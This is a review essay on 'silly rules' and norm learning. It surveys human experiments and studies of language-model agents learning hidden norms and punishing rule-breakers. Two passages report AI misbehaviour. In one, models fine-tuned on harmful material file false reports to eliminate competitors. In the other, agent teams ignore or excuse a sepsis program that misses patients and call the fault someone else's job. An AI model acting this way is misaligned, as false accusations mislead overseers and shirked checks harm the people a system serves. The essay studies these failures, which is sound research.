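The agents in the berry and planting games start with no information about norms, but a language model has already been trained on text about thousands of them. When a language-model agent joins the back of a queue, it may have learned the rule by observing the others, or it may be repeating what its training data contain about queues.

A silly rule excludes the second explanation, since no ordinary text requires writers to say "plok" instead of "therefore".

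In most of the tests described here, the silly rule is the only rule. These tests can therefore show how well a model learns norms, but they can't test the original theory's claim that silly rules help a group enforce its important rules.

### A debate with a hidden norm

In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, three agents answer 50 difficult, exam-style multiple-choice questions and debate each one over three rounds. The two background agents run on GPT-5 nano, are given the hidden norm and always follow it. The third agent, a newcomer, runs on the small model Gemma 3 4B and is not given the norm.

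If the newcomer's latest message breaks the norm, the background agents reply only "No response." The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning, so it has an incentive to learn the norm. It mostly watches the others at first and takes part more often in later questions.

Of the 48 norms, 38 are simple writing requirements, such as including a musical note, using the word "true" exactly twice or staying under 30 words. The other ten use made-up words. For example, every answer might have to begin with "gramblix".

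Some of these norms are poor tests of learning because models often follow them anyway. One requires at least three paragraphs, another the opening "Great question!" and a third the phrase "As an AI language model". Newcomers followed the three-paragraph norm most often, in 66% of rounds on average. Measuring how much of this was learned would require subtracting how often the same model writes at least three paragraphs when no norm requires it. Norms that require made-up words avoid this problem. When the norms required it, newcomers used "frim" at least three times in 55% of rounds, but opened with "zorbax" in only 19%.

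### Memory alone and four added modules

In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt includes a record of its last ten debates. Newcomers with only this memory rarely followed the norm, and their accuracy stayed below 30%. A version using Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, also mostly failed to follow it.

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a component that edits the newcomer's messages before the others see them. They tried four designs:

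| Module | What it examines | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct Edit | Debates among background agents | Rewrites the message to match their way of writing |
| Infer + Edit | Debates among background agents | States the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Accepted messages and refused ones | Looks for the difference, states the norm, then edits |
| Theory of Mind | Messages from the background agents and the newcomer | Estimates what each agent believes the norm to be, revises its own guess, then edits |

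Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best, following the norm in about 61% of rounds. Results for Infer + Edit varied widely by model, from 63% with Gemma 4 31B to 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Across the four designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% and each of the other models about 35%.

Norms that required inserting one small item, such as a symbol, were the easiest, averaging 61%. Norms that applied to the whole message, such as a length limit, averaged 32%, and those that required an exact count averaged 17%. Some of these failures may have little to do with learning, since a model can learn that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount.

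Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit component for reasoning about norms, but the improvement might also be explained by hints in their prompts. The memory-only newcomer's prompt doesn't mention a hidden norm and only tells the newcomer to find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue if the others avoid discussion. The prompts for three of the modules contain the information that the group follows a hidden norm, and the one for Theory of Mind also includes a recommendation to look for small symbols and emoticons. Direct Edit's prompt doesn't mention a norm, but it tells the model to match the others' communication patterns, which is nearly the same as telling it to comply. Giving the memory-only newcomer the same hints would show how much the modules themselves contribute.

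The Contrastive module's editing prompt probably limited its performance too. The prompt calls for plain text with "no special characters", but at least 15 of the 48 norms require them. This could explain why the module never followed some norms. With Qwen3 8B, for example, it never included the star emoji when that was the norm.

The reported results also cover 71 norms, but the paper lists only 48. Newcomers followed 20 of the 23 extra norms in less than 10% of rounds, compared with only one of the 48 listed norms. If the researchers left out norms that newcomers had failed to learn, the averages are too high. It seems more likely that the extra results come from unfinished trial runs, because newcomers inserted a target emoji in 53% of rounds and a flame emoji in 0%, though the two should be equally easy to insert.

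### Copying quirks along with the norm

People in real groups do many things that no rule requires. To imitate this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents harmless quirks, such as often using the word "side". The background agents never refused to talk to a newcomer for lacking these quirks. A newcomer that understood the norm would therefore copy the norm and ignore the quirks.

The newcomers copied both the norm and the quirks, and those that followed the norm more often also copied more quirks. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji. The Theory of Mind module correctly identified the emoji but also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements for every message. Modules that compared accepted messages with refused ones copied somewhat fewer quirks. Psychologists call this copying of quirks over-imitation. Children do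 it too, though less when it has a downside.

Many newcomers copied quirks more often than they followed the norm, but the researchers' method exaggerates this because it counted a message as over-imitation if it contained *any* of the quirks. If a newcomer had no preference for quirks, and included the required symbol and each of three quirks independently in 40% of its messages, it would still copy at least one quirk in 78% of them.

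Copying everything is also a sensible strategy when there is no penalty for it, because a message that contains every feature of the others' messages will usually satisfy the norm. To test whether a newcomer would copy more selectively when space was limited, the researchers capped its messages at 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least 12 numbered steps. A sonnet takes up roughly 110 words, which leaves little room for the answer.

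Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all modules and models. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the newcomers had been imitating indiscriminately all along and couldn't stop when imitation became a disadvantage.

Performance may also have fallen because sonnets and long lists clutter the debates that the module reads, which could make the norm harder to find even without a word limit. Testing the same long quirks without the limit would show how much of the fall comes from the clutter. The researchers infer that newcomers kept copying largely from the fact that performance fell most for those that had copied most before. Counting the sonnets would give more direct evidence.

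### What a refusal can teach

A newcomer that receives "No response." learns that its message broke the norm but not how, because a 200-word message has many features that might have caused the refusal. A berry-eating agent has fewer possible causes to consider, since it has usually eaten only a few berries before it is hit.

Still, a newcomer could learn a lot from such refusals by experimenting. If it knew that the norm required one of 32 symbols, it could identify the symbol in five messages by including 16 of them in the first, seeing whether the other agents replied, and halving the list again each time. It could also tell norms from quirks by experimenting. If it left out the word "side" and still got an answer, it would know that nobody required the word.

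None of the four modules is built to experiment like this. Each edits every message to fit its current best guess. If that guess includes the norm and three quirks, the others keep replying and the newcomer never finds out that the quirks are unnecessary. The results therefore show that these designs don't separate norms from quirks, but are weaker evidence about what a model could do if it were free to test its guesses.

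### Larger models and clearer sanctions

*NormGym* tested much stronger models on a different kind of task. The newcomer walks around a simulated café and has to reach two places in a set order without breaking a hidden norm, such as leaving only by the left door. A red X immediately appears on any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm before the tests begin.

Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests in the café, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Small models almost never did. When the prompt stated the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of tests, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The best human result for each norm averaged 88%, but that comparison favours people because about four attempted each norm and only the best result counted.

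These results support part of what Wynn and colleagues conclude. Even leading models often fail to learn an unfamiliar norm in a task unrelated to writing, where sanctions identify the offending act. But a model that succeeds in more than half of the tests does not simply "lack the capacity" to recognise what a group enforces, as they claim current systems do. Their claim that the problem isn't just one of scale also rests on a narrow range of models, and results differed greatly between those models.

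The evidence on over-imitation is mixed as well. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and made every background agent also do something irrelevant, such as pausing after each move. The model still succeeded in every test for six of the norms and never mistook the irrelevant behaviour for the norm, though the test was fairly easy because the model already handled these norms perfectly. However, 43% of the rules that Claude Opus 5 listed as the group's after the learning period were ones the group didn't have. For instance, it might correctly describe how to queue, then add areas that nobody was supposed to enter.

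The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep away from members of other social groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this rule, but revised it only after being punished itself.

This weakness matters for the 2018 account of silly rules, which depends on group members learning from what others do. A language model that barely changes its beliefs in response to others' behaviour would gain much less from watching people enforce a dress code.

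### Whether models punish the right agents

Other researchers have studied punishment by language-model agents using the public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The pot grows and the players share it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping the money.

People usually contribute more if they can pay to punish those who contribute little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain in language-model agents of any size tested. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the agents that contributed more received more punishment. Agents in the berry world also punished the wrong targets early in training, but they lost points for it and training corrected them. A language model whose weights stay fixed during the game can learn only from the conversation.

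Models also differ in whether they choose to join groups that allow punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could join a group that allowed it or one that didn't. A punisher gave up one token to take three from the target. According to *PAVE* (2026), a later study of rule-breaking by language-model agents, GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained to reason at length joined the other group and exploited it. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o always punished people who had wronged a third party, unless the researchers gave the agents individual personalities.

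Milder sanctions had little effect on small models. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) let 12 agents rate one another after each round of a public goods game and used the ratings to form new groups. Agents that contributed less than their partners received worse ratings, but these ratings raised their next contributions only slightly. Discussion before each round had an effect almost six times as large. The researchers warn that agents may all contribute the same amount just because they imitate one another, so a group's high contributions don't prove that it has a norm.

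### Agents that misuse enforcement

Competing agents can use enforcement to harm their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated marketing on social media, competition between chatbots and fishing in a shared lake. The prompts stated the norms, so the agents did not have to infer them, and any agent could report another for a violation. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some were prompted to win at all costs, and others ran on models that the researchers had trained on harmful material unrelated to the simulations, such as bad medical advice.

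Under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent. Bad actors broke the norms and also filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Models trained on the unrelated material did this in the marketing and chatbot simulations without being taught or told to. In those simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same models reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others left them fewer fish.

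The berry world discourages such abuse by penalising mistaken hits. Under Ye and Steinhardt's simplest system, a false report cost the accuser nothing.

More robust systems estimated each agent's reliability from its whole record and increased the penalty with each repeat offense. Honest agents sometimes make mistakes, so a long series of false reports is much better evidence of dishonesty than a single one. The best system removed half as many good agents as the simplest one while catching the same share of bad ones, though no system was best in every setting.

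The 2018 model assumes that members signal honestly. Ye and Steinhardt's results suggest that language-model agents may not do so when they have something to gain. If so, an additional silly rule would create more opportunities for false accusations as well as more practice for honest enforcers.

### Agents that leave checking to others

Agents that share a goal have no reason to accuse one another falsely, but they may fail to correct one another's mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, described in the task as fatal if missed.

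The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements on the test data. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

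Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two other models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models.

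Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or call it somebody else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the average gap in the sepsis task was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the analysis took these behaviours into account. In the news task it shrank only from 12 points to 10, so something else must have caused most of that gap. Even the sepsis result is only an association, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than controlling them.

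Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everybody. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

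A programmer who sends back a colleague's faulty work is doing something close to third-party enforcement, since the fault would harm the patients, not the programmer. But unlike beginners in the berry world, these models already know how to check programs, since they check their own when they work alone. Practice at checking would probably not help them much unless it also made them more willing to check in a team.

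### The experiment nobody seems to have run

The central claim about silly rules is that adding one helps a group learn or enforce an important rule. No published study appears to have tested this with language-model agents.

The nearest result comes from *NormGym*, which trained a small model on 33 of its arbitrary norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, the model never completed its task without a violation. Training it only to choose permitted moves raised its success rate to 2.0%, while training it only to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm left the rate at zero. Training it on both raised the rate to 13.7%. This fits the idea that experience with some arbitrary rules, including practice at spotting violators, helps an agent follow other rules. However, 13.7% is only seven successes in 51 tests, compared with one for the model trained only to choose moves, so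 chance could explain much of the difference. The experiment also included only arbitrary norms and never required the model to impose a sanction.

A direct test could use teams like those in the sepsis task. Every team would have an important rule, such as not submitting code without running it on real data. Half of the teams would also have a silly rule, such as starting every file with "gramblix". Any agent could reject a teammate's work for breaking a rule, and the researchers would count how often agents caught untested code.

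The result is hard to predict. An agent that saw other agents reject files over a missing "gramblix" might conclude that the team takes its rules seriously and start checking for untested code as well, or it might equally conclude that the others already check everything and leave the work to them. In the 2018 model, confidence in other enforcers can only help a good group because it keeps members from leaving, but in a team where each agent decides whether to check, it could lead all of them to skip checking.

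## Evidence from people

Köster and colleagues offered the berry experiment partly to explain why human societies have so many silly rules. The explanation depends on people learning to comply largely from punishment, carrying skill at enforcing one rule over to others, and having some reason to punish at all. Evidence from people only partly supports these assumptions. People seem to carry habits of enforcement from one norm to another, but many follow pointless rules that nobody enforces, and outside the laboratory people seldom accept a loss to punish someone who has wronged a stranger.

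### Group markers and inherited practices

One of two older explanations of silly rules is that following them is an easy way to show group membership. Someone who dresses and eats as the locals do probably shares their other expectations, which makes her a safer partner.

The other explanation is that silly rules survive because people inherit many practices without knowing how they work. Cooks who add ash to maize can't tell which steps of the recipe prevent disease, so it makes sense to keep them all, including any useless ones. Food taboos may also combine useful rules with useless ones. Köster and colleagues cite research on Fijian taboos that protect people from toxins in seafood. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, only *epeme* men, who have proved they can hunt big game, may eat certain cuts of meat. A Hadza hunter may believe that the meat makes other people ill or even kills them.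 In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) doubts that the taboo is the best solution to any problem of health or of sharing meat.

Köster and colleagues accept that both explanations account for some silly rules, but object that a society would do better to keep the number down, since enforcing and following useless rules takes effort. This objection is weaker against the second explanation, because people who can't tell which rules are useless don't know which to drop, and dropping the wrong one could be fatal.

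How often members break the rules can help tell the explanations apart. A marker works best if members almost never break it and outsiders often do. If a rule trains enforcers, some people, perhaps children and newcomers, have to break it regularly to give the enforcers practice. Markers should also be easy for strangers to see, differ from the neighbours' rules and be most common where groups mix. If silly rules are by-products of inheritance, they should cluster around activities with slow or obscure effects, such as cooking and medicine, and people should drop the useless steps once they understand the useful ones.

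The learning account predicts that groups with more silly rules will punish important violations more quickly and reliably, especially if many members are inexperienced and important violations are rare. Köster and colleagues point to research on "tight" cultures, which have many strict norms and little tolerance for deviance, and "loose" ones, which have fewer and weaker norms. But that research can't show that having more rules makes people better enforcers, because people keen to enforce rules may also adopt more of them.

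The three explanations can all be true of the same rule. An Awá man may smoke his arrow feathers because his father did, his neighbours may take the dark feathers as a sign that he is one of them, and mocking the man with bright feathers may give them practice at enforcement. The learning account doesn't explain where the rule came from, but either of the other two could.

### Whether enforcement carries over to new violations

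The most direct human evidence on this point comes from *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, an experiment with 314 adults in Quebec. Each participant read 17 short descriptions of people breaking norms, such as someone swearing at a children's daycare. Participants rated how inappropriate each act was, then chose whether they would do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid the person in future or make a derogatory remark.

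Next, they read 22 new descriptions. For each one, they guessed how an earlier participant had reacted and then saw that person's real answer. The researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment, which was gossip for some participants, avoidance for others and confrontation for the rest. Finally, everyone judged the original 17 descriptions again. Participants had never seen anyone else's reactions to those acts, so they could not copy them.

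| Punishment | Chance of choosing it, among those who had mostly seen it | Rise in the other two groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gossip | 2.55% → 5.97% | 1.01 and 0.96 points |
| Avoidance | 1.24% → 2.66% | 0.13 and 0.27 points |
| Confrontation | 1.00% → 1.64% | 0.08 and 0.09 points |

At the start, participants chose gossip 12% of the time, confrontation 10% and avoidance 5%, and did nothing the other 73%. These percentages are a statistical model's estimates for a typical participant and a violation of average seriousness. The raw shares of punishment were higher, because the worst violations and the participants who punished most often account for much of the punishment.

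The result for gossip is clear, but the rises in avoidance and confrontation were significantly larger than in one comparison group and not the other. All three groups became more punitive in general, but no group watched people who mostly did nothing, so some of that increase could come from answering the same questions twice. After 22 rounds of feedback, participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. About 93% of participants were women, and most were white and highly educated.

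Participants changed how they would respond to the violations more than how they judged them. Their average ratings of inappropriateness hardly changed. Ratings rose only for acts that a participant had first ignored and later chose to punish, by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's distinction between classifying an act as wrong and doing something about it.

The experiment is good evidence that people generalise about how their group punishes. It is much weaker evidence for the practice account, because choosing "gossip" on a questionnaire takes no skill. The researchers also didn't separate harmful acts from harmless ones. A closer test would have people watch others enforce only a dress code, then ask them what they would do about someone who endangered a child.

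Other experiments suggest that experiencing enforcement does not always lead people to enforce norms themselves. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) reports that people who have experienced institutions that punish a failure to give become more generous, but no more likely to punish others who fail to give. This may be because an institution did the enforcing, so people practiced only complying.

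People may also be more willing to punish harm than behavior that is merely unusual. In a study by Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, each member of a group of four chose between an investment that paid 20 cents to every member and one that paid 30 cents to the investor alone. An observer could then give up 5 cents to take 15 cents from any number of them. Observers punished 36% of selfish investors, whether the group had one or three. They punished only 1% or 2% of cooperators, even when just one member had cooperated.

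So unusual behaviour alone did not provoke punishment. But a silly rule is more than a common habit, because the group has declared the act forbidden, and nobody in this experiment had forbidden cooperation. The result suggests that strangers will enforce a silly rule only once the act has been declared forbidden.

### Compliance without punishment

A berry agent avoids harmless taboo berries only because others have hit it for eating them, but many people will follow a pointless rule without any threat. In the experiments in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions stated a rule to wait for the green light, but made clear that people who didn't wait would earn more. Participants acted alone and anonymously,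 and breaking the rule harmed nobody.

Between 55% and 70% of participants waited, depending on the version, and lost about half of their possible earnings by doing so. In a version with a grey area and a cross instead of a traffic light, 60% waited. A little over a fifth said they would wait regardless of what others did or thought. Many of the rest based their decision on what other people did or thought. In a later round, 77% waited when alone, but only 55% did after seeing six others break the rule.

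Gächter and colleagues also tested the effect of punishment, in a version where breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to charity. Even without punishment, 61% of participants waited. A 10% chance of losing all their earnings made almost no difference, while a 90% chance raised the share to 78%.

This does not show that people learn to comply without punishment, because the participants had all grown up among parents, teachers and police. Heyes describes how an act that others have often rewarded can become rewarding in itself. A Victorian child who earned smiles for standing up when adults came in might come to enjoy standing up for its own sake. Still, people with such habits need less enforcement than berry agents do, so they have less to gain from extra practice.

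### Children who copy pointless acts

Children pick up useless behaviour by watching others. In over-imitation experiments, an adult shows a child how to reach a goal and includes a step that doesn't help. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of children copied such a step at least once, and older children did so more often.

Children do not seem to copy a useless step mainly because they believe it is necessary, an explanation that *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls causal confusion. School-age children who copied a step later rated it as more irrational than those who left it out did. If confusion were the main cause, copying should decline as people learn how things work, but *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers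 do. Researchers have not found this tendency in chimpanzees or orangutans.

Another explanation is that children take the useless step to be a rule. Three-year-olds who have watched an adult handle an object protest when a puppet handles it differently, with remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!" A child who copies a useless step and then corrects others for omitting it has begun to enforce a silly rule, even though nobody has punished her for breaking it. This strongly supports the view that silly rules survive as part of what people inherit.

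Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that children copy useless steps because they see them as rules, though. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* tested the prediction that three- to six-year-olds would copy a useless step more often after two people had performed the task together, because a joint performance looks more like a social convention. The children copied it equally often after watching one person. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults over-imitated without knowing that they were in an experiment and without any social interaction. Those results fit a simpler strategy of copying everything first and dropping useless steps later.

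Wynn and colleagues noted that children over-imitate less when copying has a downside, so imitation alone should preserve undemanding customs better than demanding ones. It may not be enough to sustain a custom as time-consuming as the Awá men's arrow-making, which the neighbours' mockery may help sustain.

### Why anyone would punish

The berry agents receive a reward for punishing violators, but people often have to give up time, money or goodwill to do so. They may still punish violators if others punish those who don't. Suppose that a member loses 1 point by following a rule, 2 by punishing a violator and 10 by being punished. If the group punishes both violators and members who let violations pass, breaking the rule saves a member 1 point and letting a violation pass saves 2, but either one leads to a loss of 10. Everyone does best by following and enforcing the rule, whether it bans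 something harmful, such as poison, or something harmless, such as green hats.

Boyd and Richerson concluded in 1992 that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)", as they put it in their paper's title. Their examples of what a group might enforce include wearing a tie and eating the brains of dead relatives.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested the idea with public goods games in which contributing brought the group no net gain. In one version, the closer parallel to a silly rule, each group of four got back exactly what its members contributed. Members contributed an average of 1.6 units per round without punishment and 5.6 with it. In the other version, the group lost a fifth of everything its members contributed, and punishment still raised the average contribution from 0.7 to 3.4.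 Members who could punish ended that game 10.8 units poorer on average than those who couldn't.

In a follow-up survey about the harmful version, more than half of the respondents considered it very inappropriate to contribute nothing. They probably brought this attitude from ordinary life, where people are expected to do their share. The experiment therefore shows that punishment can sustain a familiar norm even when following it does no good, but not that punishment can establish just any behaviour.

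The argument also leaves open why people would punish the lenient. Köster and colleagues take up a suggestion by Henrich and Boyd that a slight tendency to punish what others punish could be enough. If members break the rule on one occasion in 100, a lenient member saves only 0.02 points per occasion on average. If other members let one in 100 of those violations pass, someone who declines to punish that leniency saves just 0.0002. Even a weak desire to conform could outweigh such small savings. Vinitsky and colleagues built a similar desire into their agents.

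However, this solution is hard to reconcile with the practice account. Enforcers get practice only if violations are frequent, and frequent violations make leniency more tempting. If members broke the rule half the time, a lenient member would save one point per occasion, and only a much stronger desire to conform would outweigh that gain.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles offer a different solution, a signalling model in which group members punish only when enough others will join in. Köster and colleagues also suggest that punishment may have begun with people who helped a victim retaliate and earned the victim's gratitude. Punishers may also gain a good reputation, since other research has found that people trust them more.

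How much people will give up to punish others is uncertain. In laboratory games, they give up money to punish those who wrong others, sometimes even when the wrongdoer will never find out. But the experimenter is always watching in a laboratory, and Heyes cites field experiments in Western countries in which people seldom punished at a loss to themselves when nobody was watching. Heyes also cites ethnographic evidence that people in small-scale societies rarely do so unless someone has seriously harmed them or their relatives. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes considerable disagreement about how far the laboratory results apply elsewhere.

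The "hefty" reward in the berry world is therefore a doubtful model of why people would risk confronting a stranger. It is more plausible as a model of mild sanctions, which require little or no compensation. Köster and colleagues say that their punishing beam could represent a raised eyebrow that makes someone feel ashamed. But raising an eyebrow doesn't involve chasing or aiming, so there is less to learn from a silly rule.

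### Whether general learning is enough

Sripada and Stich proposed that people, unlike the berry agents, are born with mental mechanisms specifically for norms. In their account, one mechanism works out the rules of a person's group, and another stores those rules and motivates the person to obey them and punish violators.

Heyes argues that young children follow norms using general processes that many animals share. They repeat what earns them smiles, and they dislike unfamiliar events. She thinks children later learn from others to think explicitly about what people ought to do, much as they learn to read. She cites brain studies in which people heard that others agreed or disagreed with their opinion of a face or a piece of music, and this activated the same systems as ordinary rewards and punishments.

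Heyes explains the children's protests at the puppet in the same way. An unfamiliar action is unpleasant to watch, and children have learned that words like "No!" and "must" make people stop. To test this, researchers could first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If she is right, the children should then protest when the puppet *copies* the adult.

Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, objects that general learning doesn't explain how norms feel. He imagines knowing that a colleague is about to lose her job. He keeps telling himself to stay quiet, which would be easier, but the pressure to tell her grows until he gives in. He expects only discomfort from telling her, so neither past rewards nor a liking for predictable events seems to explain the pressure. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, replies that she herself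 would feel only ordinary conflict in such a case, as when she can't decide whether to switch queues in a supermarket.

Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, ask which animals have norms under Heyes's account. Female fruit flies copy one another's choice of mates, which creates local traditions, but few people would say that flies have norms. Heyes answers that animals need both compliance and enforcement to count as having norms, which would exclude flies that merely copy. Monsó and Moore also ask how people got from "I do not like your behavior" to "Your behavior is inappropriate", which appeals to a standard beyond the speaker's own taste. Heyes concedes that her account needs to cover language in much more depth.

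Gonzalez-Cabrera takes a middle position, proposing that an old capacity for pursuing goals, of the kind reinforcement learning describes, evolved together with a newer human capacity for sharing goals and intentions with others.

The berry experiment partly supports Heyes, because general learners acquired both compliance and enforcement. However, they had a built-in reward for punishing, and they never judged an act to be wrong or told another agent that it was. Heyes warns that such models show only how people could learn norms, and that experiments on people are needed to find out how they actually learn them.

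### From group benefit to evolution

Köster and colleagues point out that even if silly rules help human groups, that would not explain why human groups have them. A full evolutionary explanation would have to show that people who ignore the rules don't do better than their neighbours and gradually replace them, even while the group as a whole benefits.

They argue that this problem is no worse for silly rules than for important ones. In their view, evolution produces a general inclination to punish whatever the group forbids, and that inclination is the same whether the group has one taboo or two. The difficult step is going from no rules to any, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would evolve.

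The argument is less convincing when punishing brings no reward. An agent in the berry world gains each time it correctly punishes another, so it has no reason to leave enforcement to others. But a person who has to give something up to punish could let the neighbours practise on the silly rule and still be protected by a well-trained group. The more rules there were, the more that person would save by not punishing. Köster and colleagues suggest adding competition between groups to the simulation, but to address this problem, the simulation would also have to remove the reward for punishing and let agents save effort by not doing it.

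## What the findings are taken to imply for building AI

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper for people who build AI. They warned that a machine might make two mistakes if it learned a group's rules without telling silly ones from important ones. The agents in the paper's simulations could not make either mistake because they know every rule from the start, and nobody appears to have looked for these mistakes in other systems.

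### Two mistakes about rules

An AI system that doesn't distinguish important rules from silly ones can misjudge which rules to expect in a new place. Important rules should differ between places only for a reason, while silly rules can differ arbitrarily. Suppose a delivery robot has worked in several towns where half of the rules are important and half are silly. An important rule in one town also applies in the next 95% of the time, and a silly rule 25% of the time. A robot that lumps them together finds that rules carry over 60% of the time. In a new town, it therefore gives the last town's dress code and speed limit the same 60% chance of applying, when the actual chances are 25% for the dress code and 95% for the speed limit.

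One exception to this pattern is the side of the road people drive on, which differs between countries largely by historical accident, even though driving on the wrong side can kill. A robot that had seen enough towns could also learn how much each rule varies without being told which rules are silly, so knowing which are silly helps most when the robot has little experience.

The other mistake is to treat every rule as equally important when there isn't time to follow them all. Suppose a kitchen robot has 30 minutes before guests arrive. The household expects it to check every dish for nuts, which takes 20 minutes, and to fold every napkin into a fan, which also takes 20. A robot that gives the rules equal weight might spend 15 minutes on each and leave a quarter of the dishes unchecked. It would do better to check all the dishes and leave half of the napkins flat.

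To do this, the robot has to know which rule is silly. Sanctions alone don't reveal that, so it needs to understand what each rule achieves. A robot that saw no purpose in adding ash to maize would drop the ash as readily as the napkins, and people could fall ill. When a robot is unsure, keeping a pointless rule is usually safer than dropping a useful one. People may also care deeply about a rule with no practical use, as the Awá do about dark feathers.

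### Learning local norms on the job

Developers usually try to give a model good values during training, for example by having people rate its answers or by training it on a written list of principles (constitutional AI). In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) consider such methods worthwhile but insufficient, because norms are ambiguous, differ between groups and keep changing. They want AI agents to have normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which acts drew them and adjust their behaviour.

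In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Hadfield (2025) describes a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, because she can imagine being sacked, sued or thought a fool.

This example is less worrying in today's models than in older robots. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar puzzle about a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but not phones. They point out that a language model can already distinguish the two, and that a developer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

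General knowledge helps less with the cases in the 2026 essay, which imagines an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. In one case, a local politician urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. In another, a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants the money before delivering anything more. In a third, a salesperson sends emails that insult a political party. Communities could reasonably disagree about what the agent should do, and their views could change after its training.

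Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose institutions that agents can consult while they work. Three are adaptations of existing ones.

| Institution | What it does now | What it could do for AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate authority | Confirms the identity of websites | Confirm an agent's identity and that it meets certain standards of behaviour |
| Reputation network | Collects ratings of sellers and workers | Record agents' conduct, so that others can avoid violators |
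| Hash registry | Stores digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, so that platforms can block them | Help agents recognise other material that a law or community forbids |
| Model Specification Institution | Does not exist yet | Write standards, supply training examples and answer agents' questions |

A Model Specification Institution would bring together citizens, experts or jurors, chosen by democratic procedures rather than by AI developers. For example, a retailers' association might set one up with a rule against yielding to political pressure over suppliers, and each retailer could decide whether to join. An agent unsure how the rule applied could ask the institution. Hard cases could go to a human jury, or to a program that predicts a jury's verdict and is regularly checked against real verdicts.

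These institutions would supply what Hadfield and Weingast call a classification scheme, in a form that software can use. The proposal is untested. The closest simulation is the planting game with an altar, which was a weak test because the approved colour never changed. *NormGym* provides indirect support, since strong models did much better when the prompt stated the norm than when they had to infer it. Training did not make a small model much more responsive to what others did. For current models, these results favour institutions that announce norms over learning from sanctions alone.

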